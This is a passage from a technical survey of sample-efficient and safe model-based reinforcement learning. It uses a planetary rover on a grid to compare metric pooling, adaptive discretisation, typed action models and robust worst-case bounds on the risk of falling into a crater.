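actions. The average reward per step of its policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then within $\varepsilon + 2\beta + 2\alpha(T+1)$ of the best possible, where $\beta$ is the planner's own error. The number of states does not appear. The covering number $N(\alpha)$ has taken its place.

The proof limits how often the agent can try an unknown pair. It starts with $m$ empty lists. Each time the agent tries an unknown pair, the pair is added to a list that has no entry within $\alpha$ of it. Such a list must exist, because a pair with a close entry on all $m$ lists would have $m$ close observations and would be known. The entries on each list are therefore more than $\alpha$ apart, so each list has at most $N(\alpha)$ entries, and the agent tries an unknown pair at most $mN(\alpha)$ times.

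$N(\alpha)$ is therefore the size of the largest cover from which no neighbourhood can be removed, not the size of the smallest cover. Four well-chosen squares cover the rover's grid at a radius of three, but a wandering rover could stop at nine squares, each out of range of the others, before it had covered everything. With four moves per square, a list has at most 36 entries. The rover meets at most $36m$ unknown pairs, compared with $400m$ when it counts each pair separately with the same $m$.

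The theorem requires very accurate estimates, though. The total loss always exceeds $3\alpha(T+1)$. The best width in the table gives $\alpha = 0.119$, so the loss exceeds the maximum reward even for a two-step plan. For a 20-step plan with a loss of 0.1, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0016. Reducing the noise alone to that level would take more than 13 million observations, and a bias of 0.02 per square would rule out using observations from even the adjacent square. Under this theorem, pooling helps the rover only if the ground is much more uniform than we assumed.

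The paper's example is more favourable. An agent with a camera moves through a maze and can predict what its actions would do at any place it can see. The distance between two places is zero if there is a line of sight between them and infinite otherwise. One look is enough, so $m = 1$. The triangle inequality fails because the agent may see a corner but not a second corridor that is visible from that corner. The covering number is the largest number of points that can be placed in the maze with no two in sight of each other. It depends on the layout of the walls and is small even though the maze contains infinitely many positions. If the agent plans to explore around a corner, the places beyond it may come into view, and so become known, before the agent reaches them. If predictions get worse with distance, a multiple of the ordinary distance can be added to the line-of-sight distance, but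 the agent then needs more viewpoints.

With local inference, more of the dangerous state-action pairs may become known before the agent tries them. This does not make exploration safe, because the agent still follows a plan to reach unknown states.

### Saving data without saving computation

Metric-E3 does not reduce the size of the state space. A maze with infinitely many positions still has infinitely many positions to plan over, so Kakade and colleagues assume a black-box planner and acknowledge that this sets the difficulty of planning aside.

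They name three ways to obtain one. If the dynamics have a special structure, specialised heuristics may work. If the agent can estimate the value of a given policy by regression, it can improve the policy step by step. The most general option is sparse sampling, which simulates a tree of possible futures from the current state. Its running time doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Simulating each of the rover's four moves ten times at every step gives $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, branches after twenty steps. The rover can avoid this because dynamic programming on 100 squares is easy, but a robot arm with continuous joint angles can't avoid it that way.

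Finding neighbours also takes computation. The agent may have to compare every observation with every other, which means calculating 3.2 billion distances for the 80,000 moves the table is based on.

### Pooling is different from merging

Merging nearby states into one reduces the computation needed for planning, but it loses the Markov property, which pooling keeps. Kakade and colleagues illustrate this with three merged regions that meet at a corner. An agent in the first region heads for the corner and ends up in the second or the third depending on exactly where it started, so the region alone doesn't determine the probabilities of what comes next.

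The same happens on the grid if we merge squares into two-by-two blocks. Driving east from a block's western column usually leaves the rover in the same block, but from the eastern column it takes the rover into the next block with probability 0.8. A rover that tracks only its block cannot tell which column it is in, although its earlier moves would help it guess. Pooling avoids this problem because the rover still tracks its exact square and uses data from other squares only to estimate displacement probabilities.

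Merging can still work if the merged states behave alike. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, bound the loss when states merged together differ by at most $\eta$ in their chance of reaching any given merged state. In the discounted case, if states merged together have identical rewards and the maximum reward is 1, the bound is $2\gamma\eta|\bar S|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\bar S|$ is the number of merged states. The blocks above have $\eta = 0.8$, but with 25 blocks and $\gamma = 0.95$, even $\eta = 0.01$ gives a bound of 190, although no policy can earn more than 20.

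### Pooled observations can depend on each other

The width formula for counts assumes that all observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Outcomes pooled from different squares have different distributions. Starre and colleagues show that if the observations are independent, the formula still bounds the distance between the pooled frequencies and the average of the true distributions the observations were drawn from.

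The main problem is that successive exits from a merged state need not be independent. In the counterexample, a merged state A contains states 1 and 2. From state 1 the system goes to B with probability 0.6 and otherwise to C, while from state 2 it goes to B with probability 0.4 and otherwise to C. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2. Starting in state 1, the first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6, and the second does so with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$. If the two exits were independent, both would go to B with probability $0.6 \times 0.52 = 0.312$. The actual probability is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, because an exit to B returns the system to state 1, from which B is more likely.

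Strehl and Littman had shown that the formula survives in ordinary counting, even though an agent's visits to a pair depend on earlier outcomes. Their argument requires every outcome in the count to have the same distribution, so it doesn't carry over. Starre and colleagues instead use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which holds for a martingale difference sequence: each deviation has to average zero given the ones before it, but the deviations need not be independent. For $n$ pooled observations and $k$ possible outcomes they obtain

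$$\Pr(\text{L1 error} \ge \varepsilon) \le 2^{k} e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8},$$

which roughly doubles the noise. The error here is again measured from the average of the true distributions, weighted by how often the agent sampled each one. The bias comes on top.

Whether the rover needs the larger bound depends on how it pools observations. The table used exactly 200 outcomes from each square. We can treat each square as having a list of outcomes, drawn in advance, which the rover reads in order. The first 200 entries on all the lists are independent, whatever route the rover took to read them, so the table remains valid. If the rover instead pools whatever observations it has, its slips partly determine which squares those observations come from, and it needs the larger bound. The best radius is then 4, with a width of 0.172.

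### Cells that split as data arrive

A fixed radius is too wide where the agent has plenty of data and too narrow where it has little. *Adaptive discretisation* starts with large cells and splits them as observations accumulate. *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sinclair, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdaMB, which does this for an agent that learns a transition model.

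A cell is a set of neighbouring states together with a set of neighbouring actions. At the start, a single cell covers everything. In each state, AdaMB picks the cell with the highest optimistic value among those containing that state, and takes the action at the cell's centre. The optimistic value includes a bias term proportional to the cell's diameter and noise terms that shrink with the number of visits. When the noise has fallen to about the size of the diameter, more visits would help little, so the algorithm splits the cell into cells of half the width. The algorithm thus makes the trade-off from the table separately in each part of the space. For a two-dimensional state, each further split requires 16 times as many visits as the one before.

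AdaMB assumes that rewards, values and transition probabilities are Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a constant times the distance between two points. It measures changes in transition probabilities by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. This suits continuous positions. If two rovers start one square apart and drive east, the Wasserstein distance between their next-position distributions is one square, whereas the L1 difference was 2. But a small Wasserstein distance limits the error only in quantities that change slowly with position. If the rover's next position shifts by a centimetre, its chance of falling into a crater can go from 0 to 1.

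### What more dimensions cost

At a resolution of 0.1, a unit square needs about 100 cells and a six-dimensional unit cube needs about a million. At 200 visits per cell, the square needs 20,000 visits and the cube needs 200 million. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this exponential growth as the reason naive discretisation isn't enough. Adaptive cells reduce the growth but don't remove it.

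The regret bounds show how the number of episodes needed grows with dimension. If regret over $K$ episodes grows as $K^{1-1/p}$, the average loss per episode shrinks as $K^{-1/p}$, and halving it takes $2^p$ times as many episodes. In the original bound for AdaMB, $p = d + d_S$ when $d_S > 2$ and $p = d + d_S + 2$ otherwise, where $d_S$ is the dimension of the state space and $d$ is that of states and actions together. For a rover with continuous positions and four moves, $d = d_S = 2$ and $p = 6$, so halving the loss takes 64 times as many drives. For a robot with four state dimensions and two action dimensions, $p = 10$, so it takes 1,024 times as many episodes.

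*Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2020) showed that the relevant dimension can be smaller for Q-learning, which learns values without a transition model. The bound depends on the *zooming dimension* $z$, which measures how many small cells it takes to cover only the near-optimal state-action pairs. If only a narrow band of actions is near-optimal in each state, $z$ can be close to $d_S$. The first published proof had an error because new cells inherited their parent's observations, so each observation entered the analysis many times. In the corrected algorithm, a new cell starts empty, and the agent keeps acting on the parent but occasionally updates the child instead.

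Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2021) extended the result to AdaMB in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning*. AdaMB's bound has $p = z + d_S$ for $d_S > 2$ and $p = z + 2$ otherwise, so the factor for the continuous rover falls from 64 to at most 16. They also prove that no algorithm can have $p$ below $z + 2$ in general. For the six-dimensional robot, this lower bound gives a factor of 256 if nearly all actions are near-optimal and $z = 6$. The exponential growth is therefore inherent to the problem when the agent can assume only the Lipschitz condition.

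The zooming dimension helps with actions much more than with states. Every state has a best action, so the near-optimal pairs always extend over the whole state space, including parts that a good policy never visits. In experiments, Sinclair and colleagues' algorithms refined only the states that the optimal policy visits, but the theory doesn't capture this. Zooming also has a drawback for safety, because cells stay coarse where the value is low, and a coarse cell may cover both a crater's rim and the safe ground beside it.

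Adaptive cells have since been applied in other settings, with mixed results. *Adaptive Partitioning and Learning for Stochastic Control of Diffusion Processes* (2025) extends them to continuously varying random processes with unbounded states. Kar and Singh (2024), in *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces*, treat an agent that runs without episodes. Their bound has $p = 2d_S + z + 3$, against $2d + 2$ for a fixed grid, so it is better only when $z < 2d_A - 1$, where $d_A$ is the action dimension. With two state dimensions and one action dimension, $z$ is at least 2, so the adaptive bound has $p \ge 9$ and the fixed grid has $p = 8$. The adaptive algorithm nevertheless did better in their experiments. They also assume that every policy settles into the same long-run behaviour from any starting state, which isn't true of a rover that can avoid a crater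 but cannot climb out of one.

### Kernel estimates and smoother worlds

Kernel smoothing uses every observation, not just those within a neighbourhood, and gives closer ones more weight. Long, Li and Wu (2026), in *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels*, improve the exploration bonus for such estimates. In tabular problems, the best bonuses depend on the variance of outcomes, so the agent explores less where outcomes are predictable. The usual proof requires independent observations from one distribution. Smoothing breaks this assumption, so Long and colleagues prove a new inequality for martingales to use instead.

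Their regret grows with the episode length $H$ as $H^{(d+3)/(d+2)}$, which is $H^{1.25}$ for the continuous rover. The earlier kernel method, Kernel-UCBVI, had $H^3$. For the number of episodes, they have $p = d + d_S + 1$, which they present as an improvement on AdaMB for $d_S \le 2$. This is true of AdaMB's 2020 bound, but its 2021 bound is better for the rover ($p$ is at most 4, against 5), so the gain is in the dependence on episode length.

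They also assume that the Lipschitz constant of the transitions is below 1, so that two nearby starting points move closer together, on average, with each step. This keeps small differences in position from adding up over a long episode. The rover narrowly fails to meet this condition, because two rovers that make the same move stay the same distance apart.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get much slower growth with dimension from a stronger assumption. The word "kernel" has another meaning here. It defines a class of smooth functions, and the probability density of reaching any given next state must belong to that class as a function of the current pair. Gaussian processes, another way to infer dynamics at unvisited points, use kernels in this sense too. A parameter $\nu$ measures the smoothness. With $d_A$ for the dimension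 of the action space, the best achievable regret over $K$ episodes grows, up to logarithmic factors, as $K$ to the power of the larger of

$$\frac{\nu+d_A}{2\nu+d_A} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\nu+d_A+\tfrac32 d_S}{2\nu+d_A+2d_S}.$$

The first exponent reflects how hard it is to choose actions, and the second how hard it is to learn across states. Hu and Simchi-Levi give an algorithm that attains this rate and prove that no algorithm can achieve a better one. For the robot with four state and two action dimensions and $\nu = 2$, the exponents are 0.67 and 0.71. Halving the average loss then takes about 11 times as many episodes, compared with 1,024 times under AdaMB's worst-case bound.

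They also report a gap in Vakili and Olkhovskaya's earlier proof for such models. That proof divided the space into cells and controlled the error in the value function only within each cell, but a transition that starts in one cell can end outside it, where the proof didn't control the error.

The stronger assumption excludes the terrain features that matter most to the rover. A rover in a crater stays put with certainty, and such a transition has no probability density. Transitions also change abruptly at the crater's edge, since the rover can drive away from a point just outside it but not from a point just inside. Sharp boundaries between soil and sand violate the smoothness condition as well. The fast rates apply to gently varying open ground, and the agent has to know beforehand that it is on such ground.

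## Reusing one model across states of the same type

Pooling observations by distance helps only where the rover has practised nearby. If it has learned to drive on sand at the northern end of the grid, it should be able to use those observations on sand at the southern end, even with soil in between. This requires treating two squares as similar if they have the same kind of ground.

### Relocatable action models

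Two grid maps have different squares, so their transition tables have no entries in common, even if movement works the same way on both. To carry knowledge from one map to another, Sherstov and Stone (2005), in *Improving Action Selection in MDP's via Knowledge Transfer*, split the transition model into three functions:

- The type function $\kappa$ gives the type of each state, such as soil or sand.
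- The function $t$ gives the probability of each outcome for a type and an action. On a grid the outcomes are north, south, east, west and stay.
- The next-state function $\eta$ gives the state that an outcome leads to from a particular state. "East" leads to the square on the right, or back to the same square if there is a wall in the way.

To get the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$, we add up the probabilities of all outcomes that lead there:

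$$T(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{o:\ \eta(s,o)=s'} t(\kappa(s),a,o).$$

In the north-east corner of the rover's grid, for example, driving north leaves the rover where it is with probability 0.9, because the edge blocks both the intended move (0.8) and the slip to the east (0.1).

Leffler, Littman and Edmunds (2007), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Relocatable Action Models*, named the approach after $t$, which applies to any state of the right type. Any Markov decision process can be written in this form by giving each state its own type, but then no two states share a model. The approach saves data when there are few types.

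### RAM-Rmax

Leffler and colleagues' algorithm, RAM-Rmax, is a version of R-MAX that counts outcomes per type instead of per state. The agent receives $\kappa$, $\eta$, the rewards and a threshold $M$, and has to learn only $t$. It works as follows:

1. Every state-action pair starts with the maximum value.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest value in its current state.
3. It works out from the state it lands in which outcome occurred, and adds one to the count of that outcome for the current type and action.
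4. For each type and action with at least $M$ observations, it turns the counts into probabilities and uses them in the Bellman equation for all states of that type. The other pairs keep the maximum value.
5. It returns to step 2.

When the rover drives east on sand for the $M$-th time, driving east becomes known on every sand square, including those it has never visited.

In their notation, there are $n$ states, $m$ actions, $k$ types and $l$ outcomes. With $M$ of roughly $l/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ and probability at least $1-2\delta$, the agent's policy is within $4\varepsilon$ of the best from its current state on all but order

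$$\frac{kml}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}$$

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. The bound for R-MAX has $n^2m$ in place of $kml$. For the rover, $n^2m$ is 40,000 and $kml$ is $2 \times 4 \times 5 = 40$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the formula drops from 2.6 trillion steps to 2.6 billion. A factor of 50 comes from sharing data between squares, and a factor of 20 from having five possible outcomes instead of 100 possible next squares.

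Like R-MAX, RAM-Rmax can still drive the rover into a crater to try an unknown move.

### What the rover saves and what it must be told

With two ground types and four moves, the rover has eight lists of outcome probabilities to learn. A confidence width of 0.1 with $\delta = 10^{-6}$ takes 3,444 observations per list, or about 27,500 in total, compared with 1.38 million when sampling every state-action pair separately.

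The rover can also make all these observations far from any crater. Every outcome in a count has the same distribution, so the ordinary width formula holds and pooling by type adds no bias, unlike pooling by distance. If the rover drives east on open soil 1,375 times without slipping south, it can bound the chance of such a slip below 1%, again with $\delta = 10^{-6}$, and apply that bound to a soil rim it has never visited.

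This depends on four things that the rover has to be told or take for granted:

- **The type of every square**, including squares it has not visited.
- **Where each outcome leads from every square.** This includes the positions of the edges and craters.
- **Which outcome occurred.** At the northern edge, "north" and "stay" both end in the same square. Leffler and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by giving each of the 16 possible patterns of surrounding walls its own type. The rover's grid has nine such patterns, which would mean up to 18 types and 72 lists. It is cheaper to record the attempted displacement, as before, or to leave the 36 edge squares out of the counts.
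- **That squares of the same type behave identically.** Suppose one "soil" square on a rim is really ice, where the rover slips south with probability 0.3. The rover's estimate for that square would still be 0.1, and practice elsewhere would only make the confidence width narrower.

### Why the agent needs both functions

Leffler and colleagues prove that if the rover isn't given both the types and the geometry, learning can be as hard as with no types at all. Their example is a "combination lock", a chain of $n$ states with $m$ actions. One action moves the agent forward along the chain, and nearly every other action sends it back to the start. Only one action in one state leads to the goal. Nothing is random, so trying each action once in each state is enough to learn what it does.

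Suppose first that the agent knows where every outcome leads but cannot see the types. One state in the chain is white and the rest are black, and the secret action leads to the goal only from the white state. Experience in black states doesn't help the agent find the white one, so it may have to try $m-1$ actions in each of $n-1$ states. Each failure sends it back to the start, and half the states are more than $n/2$ steps away, so the search takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps. With 100 states and four actions, the worst case is 14,850 steps, even if the agent knows from the beginning which action moves forward.

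Now suppose the agent can see the colours but doesn't know the next-state function. The secret action has the outcome "end" in every state, but "end" leads to the goal from only one of them. From the others it leads back to the start, as a reset does. The agent again has to search state by state, which takes on the order of $mn^2$ steps.

If the agent knows both functions, it can head for the nearest state whose type has an untried action. Each trip takes at most $n$ steps and there are $km$ combinations of type and action, so trying them all takes on the order of $nmk$ steps. For the lock above, which has three types including the goal, that is about 1,200 steps.

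These are worst cases, and most terrain isn't designed to hide anything. But the worst case requires only one state that looks like the rest and behaves differently, such as a single icy square on a rim.

### Experiments on a grid and with a robot

Leffler and colleagues tested RAM-Rmax on a 9 by 9 grid with 69 ordinary squares, 11 pits and a goal, using the rover's slip probabilities. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for falling into a pit and lost 0.001 for each step. Because the step penalty is so small, the best policy beside a pit is to drive directly away from it and wait for a sideways slip in the right direction. The agent then has no risk of falling in, but takes about 453 steps on average to reach the goal.

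| Algorithm | Runs before it followed the best policy |
|---|---|
| RAM-Rmax | 50 to 60 |
| R-MAX | 260 to 270 |
| Q-learning | about 2,000 |

RAM-Rmax was about five times as fast as R-MAX. This roughly matches the reduction in unknowns, from 276 square-action pairs (69 squares with four actions each) to at most 64 type-action pairs (16 types with four actions each). Both algorithms used a threshold of five observations, far fewer than the theorem requires. In five drives, the agent has a 59% chance of never seeing a slip in a given direction that occurs 10% of the time, but it keeps updating its counts after reaching the threshold. Nothing prevented falls during learning. A fall ended the run, and the agent started again.

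The second test used a Lego robot in a room four feet square, with a floor of wood and cloth. The robot moved about a third more slowly on cloth. An overhead camera and a hand-tuned colour classifier supplied the type function, and a motion-capture system tracked the robot's position. With two surfaces, three actions and a threshold of four, RAM-Rmax needed only 24 observations and finished exploring during the first run. R-MAX was still exploring most state-action pairs after 50 runs, and lowering its threshold to one didn't visibly help. Leffler and colleagues ran this experiment only once, but the gap is so large that it probably isn't due to chance. Dividing the floor into smaller squares would widen the gap, because R-MAX would have more pairs to try while RAM-Rmax would still have six combinations of surface and action.

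### Continuous positions

A real robot's position is continuous. Brunskill, Leffler and colleagues (2009), in *Provably Efficient Learning with Typed Parametric Models*, replace the list of outcomes with a displacement plus noise:

$$s' = s + \beta_{c,a} + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim \mathcal N(0,\Sigma_{c,a}),$$

where $c$ is the type of $s$. For each type and action, the agent learns the average displacement $\beta$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the size and direction of the noise. Their algorithm, CORL, is otherwise much like RAM-Rmax, and it too receives the type of every state.

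The number of observations CORL needs grows only polynomially with the dimension of the state space, whereas methods that assume only Lipschitz continuity need exponentially many. CORL assumes the form of the dynamics, so it doesn't have to cover the space. However, the number still grows with the eighth power of the dimension and, because the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, in proportion to $1/\delta$ rather than $\log(1/\delta)$. In two dimensions, with variances of at most 1, estimating $\beta$ and $\Sigma$ to within 0.1 takes 96,000 observations per type and action for $\delta = 0.05$, and 4.8 billion for $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Brunskill and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are too large for many applications. Planning can also still take exponential time.

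CORL did much better in practice than the bounds suggest. It was tested on a simulated drive to work, based on GPS records from 27 cars around Boston. Over episodes 10 to 50, it averaged 0.27 points per episode when it modelled three road types separately and 0.00 when it treated all roads alike, while Q-learning averaged −3.25. The real speeds were not Gaussian, but the Gaussian approximation was good enough to find a route.

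A Gaussian model is less suitable for safety guarantees. It gives every displacement some probability, so under the model every move has some risk of ending in a crater. The estimated chance of a rare long slip also depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution, since the rover will have seen few or no such slips.

### Learning the types from transitions

If nobody supplies the types, the agent can group pairs that behave alike. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence*, Asadi, Talebi and colleagues (2019) sort each pair's transition probabilities from largest to smallest before comparing them. Driving north and driving east on soil then belong to the same class, since both have the probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the agent knows the classes and the order of the outcomes, the regret bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|/C}$, where $C$ is the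 number of classes. For the rover, with 400 pairs and two classes, the factor is about 14.

Finding the classes takes much more data. The guarantee holds only if the confidence width at every pair is less than a quarter of the gap between classes. If soil and sand differed by 0.4 in L1 error, the rover would need a width below 0.1 at all 400 pairs, which is the precision it was trying to reach with less data. The algorithm also never merges a pair with no visits, so it cannot help with a rim the rover has avoided. In experiments with unknown classes, it clearly beat ordinary counting on a chain where every state stays reachable, but did slightly worse on a grid of four rooms.

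More recent theory reduces the amount of data needed, under stronger assumptions. In a Block Markov decision process, each observation belongs to a hidden type, and the current type and action determine the probabilities of the next type. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes how, if the agent can learn to identify the types, the amount of data needed to learn the dynamics depends on the number of types instead of the number of observations. The algorithm in *Asymptotically optimal reinforcement learning in Block Markov Decision Processes* (van Vuren, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2025) explores at random until it can cluster the observations, and then plans optimistically. Its regret over $T$ steps with $n$ possible observations is of order $\sqrt T + n$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier bound had $n^2$. The paper also proves that the $n$ term is unavoidable,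 because the agent has to find out which type each observation belongs to.

The rover doesn't fit this model, because its next square depends on where it is as well as on the ground. The proof also requires that all types be about equally easy to reach from one another, which rules out craters and combination locks.

Learning the geometry takes data from each new map too. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2019), an agent learns rules from its own point of view, such as which kind of junction a corridor leads to. Several corridors look the same from inside, so a move that has only one result in each corridor appears to have two possible results, each with probability 0.5. The agent resolves this by recording which places connect on the new map. This takes fewer samples than learning everything again, but the agent still has to make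 the moves.

### Recognising ground before driving on it

Leffler and Littman point out in *Relocatable Action Models for Autonomous Navigation* that a robot that classifies terrain from an image can identify a place's type without visiting it. In *Efficient Learning of Dynamics Models using Terrain Classification*, Leffler, Mansley and Littman (2008) used terrain classifiers this way to choose between dynamics models.

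Recent systems often replace fixed types with continuous descriptions of the ground. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) represents terrain as a weighted mix of learned patterns of motion and updates the weights as the robot drives. The robot adapted to an ice rink from a few seconds of data, but it had to collect that data on the ice. The method's forerunner, *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025), left for future work the use of camera images to predict a terrain's dynamics before the robot drives on it.

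Nye, Triest and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning*, predict how a vehicle will move over terrain before it touches that terrain. Their model looks up the terrain's shape and visual features at each point along the predicted path. They trained it on 2.2 hours of driving without snow, then tested it on data that included deep snow and thick ice. With detailed maps, its error was 17.1% below that of the best alternative, both overall and on snow. This improves the average error, but a rover at a crater's rim would need a bound on the error at that place.

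Appearance can also mislead, because surfaces such as dry asphalt and black ice can look alike although their friction differs by a factor of ten, as Borca-Tasciuc, Sharma and Djeumou (2026) note in *Beyond Semantic Classes*. If a robot has encountered such ground ten times, with friction of 0.8 seven times and 0.08 three times, the average of 0.58 describes neither surface. Their method keeps the estimates separate and weights each one by how closely that ground resembles what the camera sees now, so a cautious planner can allow for ice. If the robot has encountered little similar ground, the method relies more on a separate generative model, and the accuracy of its estimates for unfamiliar terrain depends on that model.

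## From errors at single pairs to a guarantee for a whole policy

A confidence width applies to a single state-action pair, but the rover's operators want to know the chance that a whole drive ends in a crater. To get from the widths to that chance, we need to know how errors at single pairs build up over a drive.

### How errors build up over a drive

Suppose the rover follows a fixed policy for $H$ steps, and its model has an L1 error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair the policy can reach. Imagine the real drive and a simulated drive in the model running side by side from the same square. Two lists of next-square probabilities with an L1 error of $\varepsilon$ have at least $1-\varepsilon/2$ of their probability in common. We can therefore draw the two outcomes jointly, so that both drives land on the same square with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$. While they stay together,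 the same argument applies at the next step, so the chance that they separate at some point is at most

$$1-(1-\varepsilon/2)^H \;\le\; \frac{H\varepsilon}{2}.$$

If they never separate, either both end in a crater or neither does. The model's estimate of the chance of failure within $H$ steps is therefore off by at most $H\varepsilon/2$.

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced for E3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $H = 20$, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The expression on the left follows from the overlap argument in Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024). It gives 0.64, which is not much more useful. Reducing the error to 0.001 lowers the bound to 0.01, but this takes 10,000 times as much data because widths shrink with the square root of the number of visits. Even if we know which five squares each move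 can end in, the rover would need about 34 million visits per pair instead of 3,444.

In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) use the lemma for agents that play Atari games. Their method simulates the policy in a learned model and hands control to a backup policy if the estimated chance of staying safe over the next $n$ steps is too low. Their theorem requires half the L1 error at every state to be at most the tolerated error divided by $n$. They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may be needed only at states that matter for safety. Running more simulations doesn't remove the need for it. By their formula, about 18,400 simulated drives are enough to estimate the failure probability in the model to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, but this probability may be far from the real one.

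Discounted rewards lead to a similar result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, the Bellman equation splits the error in a state's value into two parts. The current step contributes at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, because values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. The rest is the error at the next state, multiplied by $\gamma$. If $D$ is the largest error at any state, then

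$$D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ this is $190\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it comes to 19, when no policy can earn more than 20. Lobel and Parr point out that this argument lets the model misplace a fresh $\varepsilon/2$ of probability at every step, which soon adds up to more probability than there is. Their own bound is

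$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)},$$

or 9.7 for the rover. They also show that no better bound exists. In their example, the true process stays in a rewarding state for ever, while the model leaves it for a worthless one with probability $\varepsilon/2$ at each step. The rover's equivalent would be a drive on harmless ground with a model that predicts a 5% chance of disaster at every step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress has to come from training models differently, since sharper analysis of this gap won't help.

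These bounds apply to a policy fixed in advance. If the agent instead picks the policy that looks best in the model, that policy can fall short of the truly best one by twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

### Worst-case evaluation

The simulation bound depends only on the largest error at any pair. But confidence widths differ between pairs, and an error is harmful only if it makes the model underestimate the probability of moving toward danger. Worst-case evaluation accounts for both by finding, among all models that the confidence widths allow, the one in which the policy does worst. A Markov decision process with such a set of models is called a robust Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) introduces the theory. In an interval Markov decision process,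 the set is defined by a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability.

If the sets for different pairs are independent of each other, we can find the worst case one pair at a time. Let $F_h(s)$ be the worst-case chance of failure within $h$ steps from $s$, with $F_h = 1$ in a crater and $F_0 = 0$ elsewhere. Then

$$F_h(s) = \max_{p\,\in\,\mathcal P(s,\pi(s))}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,F_{h-1}(s'),$$

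where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of next-state probabilities that the data allow at $(s,a)$.

For example, suppose the rover is about to drive east with a crater directly to the south. Its intervals are 0.75 to 0.85 for landing east and 0.05 to 0.15 for each of the two slips. From earlier rounds of the calculation, it knows that the worst-case chance of failing in the rest of the drive is 0.02 from the eastern square and 0.01 from the northern one. One backup works as follows:

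1. Every outcome gets its lower limit, which is 0.75 for east and 0.05 each for north and south. This leaves 0.15 to distribute.
2. The worst outcome, the crater, gets as much of it as its upper limit allows. That is 0.10, which brings the crater to 0.15.
3. The next worst outcome, the eastern square, gets the remaining 0.05 and ends up at 0.80.

The result is $0.15 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.1665$. With the estimated probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would be 0.117. An L1 width of 0.1 gives the same worst case as the intervals here, because it allows 0.05 of probability to move from the northern square to the crater. MBIE shifts probability in the same way, but toward the best outcome.

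The rover repeats this for every square and every remaining step, which takes little more computation than ordinary dynamic programming. To choose a policy rather than only evaluate one, the rover picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk in each square.

If the set of models contains the true one, a policy's true risk can't exceed its worst-case risk over the set. The guarantee therefore holds with at least the probability that the set contains the true model. It also covers all policies at once, so the rover can compare millions of policies on the same data and choose the best without weakening the guarantee.

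*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to learn such intervals. For each pair and next state, the agent treats the outcomes as tosses of a biased coin and computes a confidence interval for the bias. It divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among all the intervals. For a pair it has never tried, every interval runs from 0 to 1.

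*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that guarantees of this kind became much more conservative on a larger grid world, and attributed this to dividing $\delta$ among more transitions. The data needed grows only logarithmically as $\delta$ is divided further, so having fewer observations per transition probably matters too. The paper instead computes a guarantee directly from observed runs, and the quality of this guarantee depends much less on the size of the grid. This works well in a simulator, but on the planet the rover would have to carry out the runs before it had any guarantee.

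Worst-case evaluation can still give a risk that grows with $H$. Suppose a policy circles on open ground, where no sequence of slips can bring the rover next to a crater, and the L1 width is 0.1 at every pair. Without knowledge of which squares a move can reach, the set includes a model in which every move jumps into a crater with probability 0.05, so the worst-case risk over 20 steps is again 0.64. Knowing that a move never takes the rover further than the next square rules out such models and reduces the worst-case risk to zero.

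### Closed sets

The last example works because the rover never has to leave a closed set. A set of state-action pairs is closed if every state that can follow a pair in the set also appears in a pair in the set. If the set contains no failure states, an agent that starts inside and takes only actions from the set never fails. Each step takes it to a state where it again has such an action, so the risk per step is zero and does not accumulate, however long the run.

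The exact probabilities don't matter here. Even an L1 error of 0.5 at every pair would do no harm, as long as the agent knows which next states are possible.

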